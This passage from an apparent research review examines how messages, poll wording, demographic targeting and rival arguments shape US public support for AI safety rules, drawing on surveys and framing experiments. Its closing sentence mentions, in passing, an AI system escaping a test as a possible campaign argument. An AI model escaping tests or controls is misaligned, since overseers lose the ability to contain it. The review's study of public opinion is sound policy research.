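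Toscano and Stone don't report agreement with the quotations by party, so the test can't show that Hawley's claim appeals to both sides. They do report strong support for regulating AI among both Trump-aligned and Harris-aligned voters. Overall, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. The reporting requirement fits Hawley's complaint, but people may support it without sharing his view of the elite.

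Naming the speaker could change the results. In a Pennsylvania poll taken after Pope Leo and President Trump had quarrelled over the war with Iran, 75% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans had a favourable view of the pope (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The pope has also issued an encyclical on AI since the survey (Scanlon, *Pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical*), so more people may now recognize his words.

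The best source for figures by party is *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, a firm that advises Democrats. The firm showed voters pairs of opposing statements, and the table gives the share who chose the populist statement in each pair.

| Statement chosen | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elite has rigged things in America | 64% | 88% | 67% | 41% |
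| Helping workers who lose jobs to AI matters more than incentives for tech companies, even if it limits profits | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 55% | 64% | 55% | 46% |

Harris and Trump voters were 47 points apart on whether the elite has rigged the country, but only 17 or 18 points apart on AI companies. More Trump voters considered America mostly fair (47%) than rigged, yet they chose workers over tech profits by two to one. A campaigner speaking to conservatives might therefore do better to open by criticizing AI companies than by claiming that the whole American system is rigged, as one FrameWorks message did. However, these are differences in baseline support, so they don't show which opening would persuade more people.

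*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, attacks the poll as a Democratic messaging exercise built on false choices. The criticism of the choices is fair, because the question about workers sets their interests against companies' profits and combines new jobs and health care in one answer. ITIF's objection that talk of a rigged economy primed respondents is less convincing, because Blue Rose asked about the rigged system in December 2025 and about workers and profits in a separate survey in March 2026.

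Blue Rose also ran experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. This is evidence that the videos can increase support for candidates, not for safety rules. The example script told viewers that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. It also promised them a guaranteed job, income and health care. The job-loss claim or any of these promises could have produced the effect.

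No published experiment compares how the civil rights and populist versions affect support for AI safety rules. The nearest evidence is cwcp's *Kitchen Table Populism Wins*, which reports a study of general political messages. Economic populism did significantly better than messages about how the right scapegoats minorities, in every demographic group and even among Democrats. This result may not carry over to AI, because criticism of scapegoating is aimed at politicians, while the civil rights case against AI describes a fault that engineers and regulators could fix.

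### Who people expect to gain

Many workers already believe the central claim of the populist version. In June 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans in the workforce for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. The group's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51% thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while 6% thought workers would get most or all of the benefits. About one in seven expected nobody to benefit. As NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) notes, Ipsos used a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random, so the figures are probably more representative than those from opt-in panels.

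Two-thirds of the workers expected AI to make work worse, with little difference by race, gender, education or income. Expectations about their own jobs varied more. Among college graduates, 46% thought AI would improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to expect AI to replace their job (12% and 4%). The two versions of the fairness message therefore overlap, since a campaigner who talks about lost jobs is also describing a risk that Black workers feel more strongly. The gains so far may also be uneven. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already.

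People can expect AI to enrich the country without expecting much for themselves. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults. Those who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but those who thought it would create more jobs trailed those who didn't by 30. This may be why promises of general prosperity do poorly. In Blue Rose's polling, 56% distrusted leaders who say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, and 36% trusted them.

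The Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans think AI will also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while only 7% think it will narrow it. Democrats (60%) were more likely than Republicans (45%) to expect a wider gap.

Because these beliefs are so common, a message that AI benefits the rich may not change many minds. It could still make people care more about the issue or lead them to connect it with a particular law. But the law they think of first may not be a safety rule. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents want everyone to receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults leaned towards public ownership, retraining and investment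 in AI safety.

A tax on AI profits wouldn't make AI systems safer. It could weaken support for a pause, because people who receive a yearly payment funded by the tax would have a reason to want AI companies to keep growing. Complaints about concentrated power lead more directly to safety rules than complaints about concentrated wealth. Someone who objects to a few executives deciding what risks everyone should bear has a reason to want outside audits and a government able to block a dangerous release, even if the profits are shared equally.

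*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered for June 2026, could help separate concerns about fairness from concerns about concentrated power. It randomly varies whether participants see information about capital, and it measures support for regulating AI separately from support for taxing wealth. If the information increased support only for the tax, campaigners for safety rules would have reason to talk less about who gets the money and more about who makes the decisions.

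## Whether age, gender and party groups respond to different messages

Drawing on research in science communication, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) argue in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* that messages work best when they fit the values of their audience. On this view, campaigners need a different message for each group.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that groups start with different views but change them in the same direction and by similar amounts when given the same information. If that holds for AI, a campaign can look for the message that works best and use it for everyone.

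### How far apart the groups start

Polls mostly measure what groups already think about AI, not how they respond to different messages, and the results on age conflict. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 73% of likely voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34, and calls this the widest demographic split in its survey of 1,007 people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports almost no age gap on a similar question put to 3,488 adults less than two weeks later.

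On other questions, younger people were more negative than older people. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both asked about AI's effect on the country. In the table, the youngest group is 18 to 34 for the AI Policy Institute and 18 to 29 for the others. The oldest group is 65 and over for all of them.

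| Source | View | Youngest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | More concerned than excited about AI | 41% | 73% |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited about AI | 55% | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, February | AI will be bad for society over the next 20 years | 48% | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will be bad for the US over the next 10 years | 47% | 30% |
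| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% |

The AI Policy Institute found a 32-point gap between age groups, while Pew found a gap of only four points. Some of the institute's age bands contain as few as 200 people, which would make the margin of error on its gap about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the institute used opt-in panels, while Pew and Annenberg use probability panels. Young people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually keen on technology. The questions also differed, with the institute asking about the growth of AI and its risks and Pew asking about AI in daily life.

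Probability panels have weaknesses too, because many people decline to join or drop out later. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its February survey. But young adults were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the country in two of these panels, so a campaign shouldn't assume that they need more convincing than older adults.

The age gap has also changed quickly. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% to 55%. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 43% to 61% by 2023 and then levelled off. A campaign planning its messages in 2023 would have seen a 19-point gap, which has since almost disappeared.

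Fox News polling found opposite age gaps when it asked different questions. Balara reports that when voters had to choose between careful AI development and staying ahead of countries like China, under-30s were more likely than people aged 65 and over to prefer a slower pace. But when Fox News asked only whether the use of AI was moving too fast, the older group was more likely to say yes. Older Americans care more about US leadership in AI, so they may dislike the pace and still want the US to keep up.

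The gender gap is more consistent. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports smaller gaps in the same direction. In February, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to be bad for society, and 68% of women and 58% of men thought it was advancing too quickly. Women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots, so the gap isn't simply due to women never having tried them.

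Differences by race are also fairly clear. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of White adults in the same survey expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 36% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 24% of Asian adults. Asian adults were still more optimistic after the researchers accounted for age, gender, income and education, although Pew interviewed them only in English. Most adults in each of the four groups thought AI was advancing too quickly.

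Income and education are harder to interpret. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56% of people with household incomes under $50,000 worried about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. In 2021, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people with more education and higher incomes were more supportive of using AI. People with higher incomes were also more likely to want it regulated, so a campaign for safety rules could still win support from people who like the technology.

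### When targeting pays

Targeting means sending each group the message that works best on it. Targeting may not help a campaign, even if groups respond differently. Suppose researchers test two pairs of messages on equal numbers of women and men and find the following increases in support for a safety rule.

| Pair | Message | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 6 points | 4 points | 5 points |
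| | B | 4 points | 3 points | 3.5 points |
| Second | C | 6 points | 3 points | 4.5 points |
| | D | 4 points | 5 points | 4.5 points |

Targeting helps only when different groups respond best to different messages. Message A raises support more among women than men, but it beats B with both, so the campaign should send A to everyone. If the choice is between C and D, the campaign should send C to women and D to men. This raises support by an average of 5.5 points, one point more than sending either message to everyone.

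Research on political advertising suggests that differences between groups are usually small. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), by Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, pooled 59 experiments with 34,000 participants during the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied little with viewers' party. However, most viewers already had firm opinions of the candidates, so messages about an unfamiliar safety rule could have larger effects that vary more between groups.

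Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested targeting directly in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They first tried advertisements on two policy issues and used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom. They then compared the targeted advertisements with other strategies, including showing everyone the single advertisement that had done best overall. Targeting was at least 70% more effective on average. If the best single message raised support by three points, a 70% advantage would raise that to about five.

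The advantage was real but appeared mainly on one of the two issues. Choosing advertisements by more than one personal characteristic did not improve results further, so the study gives little support to campaigns that divide the public into dozens of narrow segments.

The best-known argument for separate messages comes from the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, whose method, moral reframing, is to argue for a policy from values its opponents already hold. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they found that describing pollution as contamination, an appeal to purity, largely closed the gap between conservatives' and liberals' views on the environment. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) describes a similar result for health insurance. Conservatives were more likely to support universal coverage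 when told it would reduce the number of infected people than when told that everyone deserves to be healthy.

*Resolving the progressive paradox* (2023), a later study of 4,138 participants by Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer, supports the method. Conservatives and, unexpectedly, moderates were more willing to back a candidate who defended progressive economic policies by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition than one who appealed to equality and social justice. The moderates' response makes the result weaker evidence for targeting, because a framing that gains conservatives and moderates without losing liberals could be used with everyone.

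Part of the conflict with Coppock comes from what the studies compared. Coppock mainly looked at how different groups responded to the same message, while Feinberg and Willer wrote pairs of messages that appealed to opposing values. Such messages may divide groups that would respond alike to an ordinary one. Many reframing experiments also had only a few hundred participants, so any significant differences they found between groups are probably exaggerated.

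Without a control group, we also can't tell whether conservatives preferred the purity argument because it attracted them or because the fairness argument put them off. In the first case, a campaign should write them a special message, but in the second, it could stop using the fairness argument with mixed audiences.

### What experiments on AI have found

Castelo and Ward ran one of the few tests of whether messages about AI affect political groups differently. They wanted to make conservatives more comfortable with AI in health care. In the first of two experiments, 400 Americans read either that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people or that it would give people more equal access to good care. They then averaged the answers to three questions about support for using AI in health care.

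| Group | Support after the purity argument | Support after the fairness argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 6.76 | 6.51 |
| Liberals | 7.07 | 7.90 |

The difference among conservatives could easily have been due to chance, but the comparison included only 54 of them. Among the 250 liberals, support was clearly lower after the purity argument, which was written for conservatives. Responses to the two arguments therefore differed with ideology because liberals disliked the purity argument. The evidence for this difference was weak (P = 0.043), and it appeared on only one of three measures of conservatism.

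The second experiment included only conservatives and used a stronger version of the conservative argument, which added appeals to patriotism and America's tradition of innovation. Support averaged 6.23 after this argument and 6.26 after the liberal one, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. With 188 people in the analysis, the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for moral reframing but not a modest one. Castelo and Ward suggest that a trusted conservative speaker might have done better than university researchers.

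These experiments tested arguments for using AI, and conservatives in the same research trusted it less than liberals did. A campaign for safety rules wouldn't have to overcome that distrust and might benefit from it. Castelo and Ward also found no evidence that the effects differed by gender, although women trusted AI less than men in all their studies, so groups that start with different levels of trust may still respond similarly.

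The other evidence about groups in the debate over AI is mostly weaker, because it compares something other than the effects of messages.

| Source | Finding | Does it show a difference in effects? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Older voters are more concerned about AI | No, it compares starting views |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | People over 65 ranked messages about jobs highly | No, it ranks messages without a control group |
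| Engagious | Liberals found AI executives' warnings more convincing than conservatives did | No, it reports reactions in focus groups |
| Castelo and Ward | Liberals, but not conservatives, responded worse to purity than to fairness | Yes, but weakly and without a control group |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Writing a story about science funding changed attitudes mainly among people who knew little about it | Yes, but not on AI and not between demographic groups |

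The FrameWorks Institute ran the largest set of message tests on AI but published no results by party or race. In the experiment on the threat from China, Democrats' and Republicans' opinions shifted in parallel, which fits Coppock's view, though that experiment wasn't about AI either.

What a group already believes about AI does not always predict which messages it will like. In Pew's June survey, people aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (63%, compared with 72% to 74% in younger groups). Yet in the Seismic Foundation's test, they were among those who most liked messages about jobs.

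Polls disagree on whether young people are especially worried about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about job losses, while CBS News found younger people somewhat less likely to foresee them. YouGov (2026) found young adults more likely than older ones both to worry that AI will replace jobs they depend on and to believe that its economic gains will benefit everyone. A message about jobs might work well on people who hold both views, or they might discount it because they expect everyone to benefit.

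### Values and attitudes to risk

If a campaign does want to divide its audience, age and gender may be the wrong way to do it. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 and measured four attitudes that they call cultural values:

- Individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism, support for more equality between groups.
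- Risk aversion, a general dislike of taking chances.
- Techno-skepticism, discomfort with new technology and distrust of those who develop it.

They then built a statistical model of support for government regulation of AI. A version that included age, gender, race, education, income, politics and whether people expected to benefit from AI explained 8.4% of the variation in people's answers. Adding the four values raised this to 20.1%. The rest came from things the researchers didn't measure or from chance in how people answered.

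Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured techno-skepticism partly by asking whether technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who think so about technology in general will probably think so about AI. Individualism and egalitarianism are more useful for choosing a message, because they might show whether someone would rather hear about personal freedom or fair treatment. But the study didn't test any messages, so its results show only that values help predict people's starting views.

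In the same model, people who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more supportive of using it, but this expectation had little to do with their views on regulation. An appeal to self-interest that persuades people AI will make them worse off might therefore reduce their support for using AI without increasing their support for safety rules.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used a statistical method to group 5,255 participants in an earlier Pew survey by how similarly they answered nine questions, and chose four groups. Six of the questions were about particular worries, such as biased decisions, invasion of privacy and job losses. The other three covered excitement, trust and regulation.

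| Profile | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned about each risk |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned about each risk |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed levels of concern, with the most trust and excitement |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned about each risk |

Demographics and politics did little to predict which profile a person belonged to. The pseudo-R² was 0.025, meaning these characteristics improved the model's fit by 2.5% over a model without them. Gender mattered most for the Ambivalent profile, where men's odds of belonging were about twice women's. Education made almost no difference.

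The age results may explain some of the contradictions between polls. People aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be either Ambivalent or extremely alarmed. If older people tend to have moderate worries, they will look more concerned than the young on a question that counts mild concern, and less concerned on one that counts only strong pessimism. Annenberg's figures fit this explanation, since 30% of under-30s but 14% of people aged 65 and over expected AI's effect on the country to be "very negative".

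The results for Black respondents also depend on the question asked. Their odds of being extremely alarmed were 1.4 times those of White respondents, but they were less likely to tell Pew in February that AI would be bad for society. Someone can worry intensely about biased decisions or stolen data and still expect AI to do as much good as harm.

Rafe and colleagues see the profiles as distinct audiences for communication, but three of the four differ mainly in whether people chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" for every risk. Some people may just prefer stronger words. The two largest profiles also had similar views on regulation, with 65% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 67% of the extremely alarmed saying it had not gone far enough, so frightening Pragmatists more might not increase their support for a law.

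Grouping people by how often they use AI may also be useful. Annenberg found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This gap is larger than the one between the youngest and oldest adults. Although heavy users are less pessimistic, young people both use AI more and are more pessimistic about it than older people. A campaign that treats young people as one audience would group enthusiasts with some of AI's harshest critics.

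### A test that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would describe the same rule, such as mandatory safety tests before release, to everyone. A control group would read only this description. Four other groups would each also read a message on one theme: jobs, children, loss of control or concentrated power. Several people should write versions of each message, so that one weak text doesn't make a whole theme look ineffective. Participants would then say whether they supported the rule.

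The researchers would preregister their group comparisons, such as people over and under 45, women and men, and Republicans and Democrats. They would also measure participants' values and use of AI before showing them a message, since the message could change their answers.

Detecting a five-point difference in a message's effect between two groups of equal size takes about 12,000 people, with 6,000 seeing the message and 6,000 in a control group. Testing four messages against one control group would take 30,000. Comparing the effects of those four messages across three pairs of groups makes 12 comparisons, and a standard correction for that number raises the total to about 53,000. The party comparison would need still more people because it leaves out independents.

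Researchers could reduce these sample sizes by also asking participants about the rule a few months before the experiment. When Annenberg asked the same people twice, four months apart, what effect AI would have on the country, the correlation between their answers was 0.64. If earlier answers about the rule predicted later ones equally well, the experiment would need 59% as many people (1 − 0.64²), or about 31,000.

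The researchers would then need a second experiment to find out whether targeting is worthwhile. The message that ranks first in each group will have done so partly by luck, so its measured effect will tend to be too high. The second experiment should therefore randomly assign new participants to receive either the best message for their group or the best message overall. Detecting a two-point advantage for targeting would take about 19,000 people. If the experiment found no advantage, any real one would probably be smaller than two points, and most campaigns could reasonably send everyone the same message.

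## Whether support survives new wording, rival arguments and time

A message that raises support for a safety rule is of little use if the support disappears before legislators vote. By then, people will have heard opponents describe the rule differently and argue against it, and they may have forgotten the original message.

### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters included eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI (*AI Toplines*, 2026). A majority favoured oversight on every question, with support ranging from 59% to 78%.

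| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards, or no regulation of AI developers | 78% | 8% |
| A law requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| More safety review, or more focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review before release, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
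| A formal safety review process | 65% | 19% |
| Safety standards led by the government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Tests by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for oversight persists when the wording changes. It probably does, but the questions also describe different policies. For example, support was 12 points higher when companies would run the tests than when government experts would. Both questions included arguments for and against, so the gap may exist because some people don't want the government testing companies' products.

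The 78% is also partly due to a weak alternative, which put all responsibility for illegal activity on AI's users rather than its developers. Support for oversight was 13 to 16 points lower when the alternative was voluntary review or standards set by companies.

Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. The institute mentions split-sample experiments in its description of its methods, in which random parts of the sample answer different wordings. But the published results don't mark any policy question as going to only part of the sample. If everyone answered every policy question, they read about cyberattacks and bioweapons in the first one before reaching the others.

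On three further questions about control, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. None of these questions mentioned a downside or an opposing argument, and some people tend to agree with any reasonable statement. The question about Congress also began with the claim that the risk is serious, which left no clear answer for someone who doubted the risk but saw no harm in precautions.

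The off-switch question didn't describe a mechanism either. The institute mentions several, including controls on specialized chips, withdrawing access to a model and cutting power to a data centre. People who like the idea of an off switch might disagree about which to build and who should control it.

The AI Policy Institute wants regulation. Its mission statement, included in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, lists shaping public opinion and pressing lawmakers to act, as well as measuring opinion. But it publishes the full wording of its questions, and another pollster got a similar result with a question that mentioned the downsides of both options. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 62% of voters wanted strict rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while only 20% preferred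 fewer rules even if this increased the risk.

### Majorities that depend on the alternative

The institute also asked voters about a ban on new data centres in their community and a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research showed that such systems would be safe. Voters compared each ban first with having no AI-specific rules, and then with safety rules. The table shows the share who chose the ban.

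| Ban | Group | Instead of no AI rules | Instead of safety rules | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New local data centres | All | 57% | 38% | 19 points |
| | Democrats | 63% | 44% | 19 points |
| | Republicans | 49% | 29% | 20 points |
| | Independents | 59% | 41% | 18 points |
| More powerful AI | All | 63% | 21% | 42 points |
| | Democrats | 73% | 26% | 47 points |
| | Republicans | 56% | 18% | 38 points |
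| | Independents | 60% | 19% | 41 points |

These falls can occur without anyone changing their mind. Someone who likes safety rules best, a ban second and no rules least will choose the ban in the first comparison, where the alternative is no rules, and reject it in the second, where the alternative is safety rules. If the same people answered both questions about data centres, at least a third of those who first chose the ban (19 of 57) were not committed to it. Support for the ban fell by about the same amount in every party, although Democrats were more likely to choose it both times.

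A campaign for a pause could truthfully report that 63% of voters would ban more powerful AI, while an AI company could truthfully report 21%. The lower figure is more relevant when legislators can choose safety rules instead, and the higher one when they can't agree on any rules and must choose between a ban and doing nothing.

Safety rules won only a plurality against the data-centre ban (47% to 38%), and Democrats split evenly. The safety-rules option also included job protections such as retraining, so some voters may have chosen it for those rather than for AI safety.

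### The polls on SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 published polls that seemed to contradict each other. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), conducted in July, summarized the bill and gave arguments from both sides. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports an August poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The American Prospect compared the wording of the two sides' polls and reported a May poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill. In September, the AI Policy Institute wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI.

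| Poll | What people read about the bill | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | Tests for catastrophic risks, such as a power grid shutdown, with no opposing argument | 77% | not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | A new state agency and fines for small startups, with only an opposing argument | 28% | 46% |
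| AI Policy Institute and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's question did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. Just before answering, people read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill itself.

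The Chamber's claim about the agency had some basis, because the bill would have created a state division to oversee developers when the Chamber ran its poll. Legislators removed the division a few days later. But the warning about small startups was misleading, because the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. The Chamber also emphasized the least popular of the eight provisions in the July poll. The new division had 53% support, while 74% supported requiring safety measures.

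The September poll is the best guide to what Californians thought after a short, fair description, because people on both sides of the debate had agreed on the wording. But its other questions suggest that some of the support was weak. Only 54% agreed more with the supporters' arguments than with the opponents', and only 48% sided with the supporters when the question named prominent people and organisations on each side. Similarly, 59% supported the bill in July, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it and 38% were unsure.

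Few people follow state bills closely, so most respondents probably relied on the pollster's description, and the pollsters described very different laws. The polls therefore don't show that Californians lacked real opinions about AI safety. For a campaign, this means that general support for safety tests may not carry over to a particular bill if people first hear about it from its opponents.

### A political message in three countries

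Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political arguments about AI in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or none:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
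- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, combined both predictions and promised both kinds of policy.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and gave their reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, each closely matched to one of the statements. The table shows the control group's results and how many percentage points higher or lower the results were after each statement. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

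| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6* | +6.7* | +4.0* |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0* | +0.8 | −3.5* |
| Chose the optimistic petition | 12% | −1.3 | −0.9 | −3.4* |
| Chose the balanced petition | 16% | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Chose the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3* | +0.9 | −1.4 |

The fall of 2.6 points after the optimistic statement is the least certain of the effects on demand for intervention. A test that didn't adjust for participants' characteristics gave a P value of 0.095, above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increases after the other two statements were clear in both analyses.

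A "yes" to the question about intervention could mean support for subsidies or for restrictions, because the optimistic politician also promised to intervene, by promoting AI. The reasons people gave are more informative. The pessimistic statement made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, and the optimistic one made them 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market argument. None of the statements was about safety tests or loss of control, so the experiment is better evidence about how AI messages work in general than about support for safety rules.

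When people chose among specific policies, the statements' effects differed less. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for stronger regulation of AI and social media or for breaking up big technology companies, which the researchers counted together. Differences in attention may explain this. Unlike the control group, people who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Younger, less educated and poorer participants were more likely to drop out at that stage, and those who remained may have been more willing to read a list of nine policies and select several. Reweighting the groups to match on age, gender, education, income and employment didn't weaken the main results, but it couldn't correct for differences in attention.

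### Who changed their minds

Before the experiment, participants described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. An AI model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic, while most of the rest expressed no clear view.

Battiston and colleagues found that the statements mostly weakened the views people already had. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. The pessimistic and balanced statements increased concern about job losses mainly among optimists. This is encouraging for campaigners trying to reach people who don't share their views, but pessimists' concern may have risen less partly because it was already high.

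The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the increase was not significant.

Age seemed to affect how the pessimistic statement changed people's willingness to sign a petition. Willingness rose by 6.7 points among people over 65 and fell by 1.8 points among people under 35, though the fall could easily be due to chance. The 8.5-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about seven points. However, the result for people over 65 was one of 36 comparisons with the control group, so it may be a false positive. A new experiment should test the age difference before a campaign relies on it.

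### Whether politicizing AI reduces mobilization

The paper's main claim is that politicizing AI makes people less willing to act. This holds for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what most campaigners for AI regulation say. Given the margin of error, the pessimistic statement's true effect was probably between a fall of 1.7 points and a rise of 3.3.

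The balanced statement increased demand for intervention by 4.0 points but reduced willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points. People who hear that the future is uncertain and that a politician will take care of both sides may decide that the government should act but see no need to act themselves. The fall in willingness came mainly from participants with no clear view of AI's effect on jobs, whom a campaign might hope to recruit.

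People's stated willingness to sign a petition is also a poor predictor of whether they will sign. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one, but only 320 people, or roughly 3%, did so when they received a link at the end of the survey. Of those 320, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

The researchers could see who clicked on the link but couldn't match these signatures to the statements people had read. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether any statement reduced actual signing, and a three-point difference in what people say they will do might amount to a fraction of a point in what they do.

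The balanced petition received the most signatures, even though participants in a follow-up survey associated it less with anger and fear than the other two petitions. This also complicates the Social Change Lab's finding that anger predicted action. Anger may help mobilize people already opposed to AI, while a moderate request may attract more people overall.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, which they define as division between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. Their index is four times the product of the shares of people choosing each petition, so it would reach 1 if half the public chose each. Relative to the control group, the index fell by 0.095 after the balanced statement and 0.037 after the optimistic one, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one. The index could also fall because people stopped signing anything, as many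 did here, rather than because they came to agree.

The experiment tested only a mild form of politicization. Each participant read one speech by an unnamed politician with no stated party or opponent. In a real campaign, rival politicians would attack each other's claims for months.

### Two months later

The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. By then, the groups no longer differed significantly in their demand for intervention (P = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy.

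This follow-up could have detected the pessimistic statement's original effect of 6.7 points if all of it had lasted. But if those who returned were spread across the groups as before, the margin of error would be nearly five points, so a remaining effect of two or three points could have gone undetected. In the meantime, the United States had also elected Donald Trump and Germany's government had collapsed, which may have overwhelmed the effect of a short statement about AI.

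Given this result, an increase in support measured minutes after a single message is weak evidence of what people will think when a bill comes to a vote. A campaign could still have a lasting effect, because it would repeat its message.

### Hearing both sides

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out that most framing experiments measure opinions only once, although political debates go on for months. Druckman and another political scientist, Dennis Chong, had already studied how people respond to competing arguments.

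In experiments published in 2007 on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, competition between opposing frames reduced their influence but didn't eliminate it. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it. So if a campaign's best argument is that an AI system has already escaped a test, an opponent probably can't defeat it just by repeating a vague warning about red tape.

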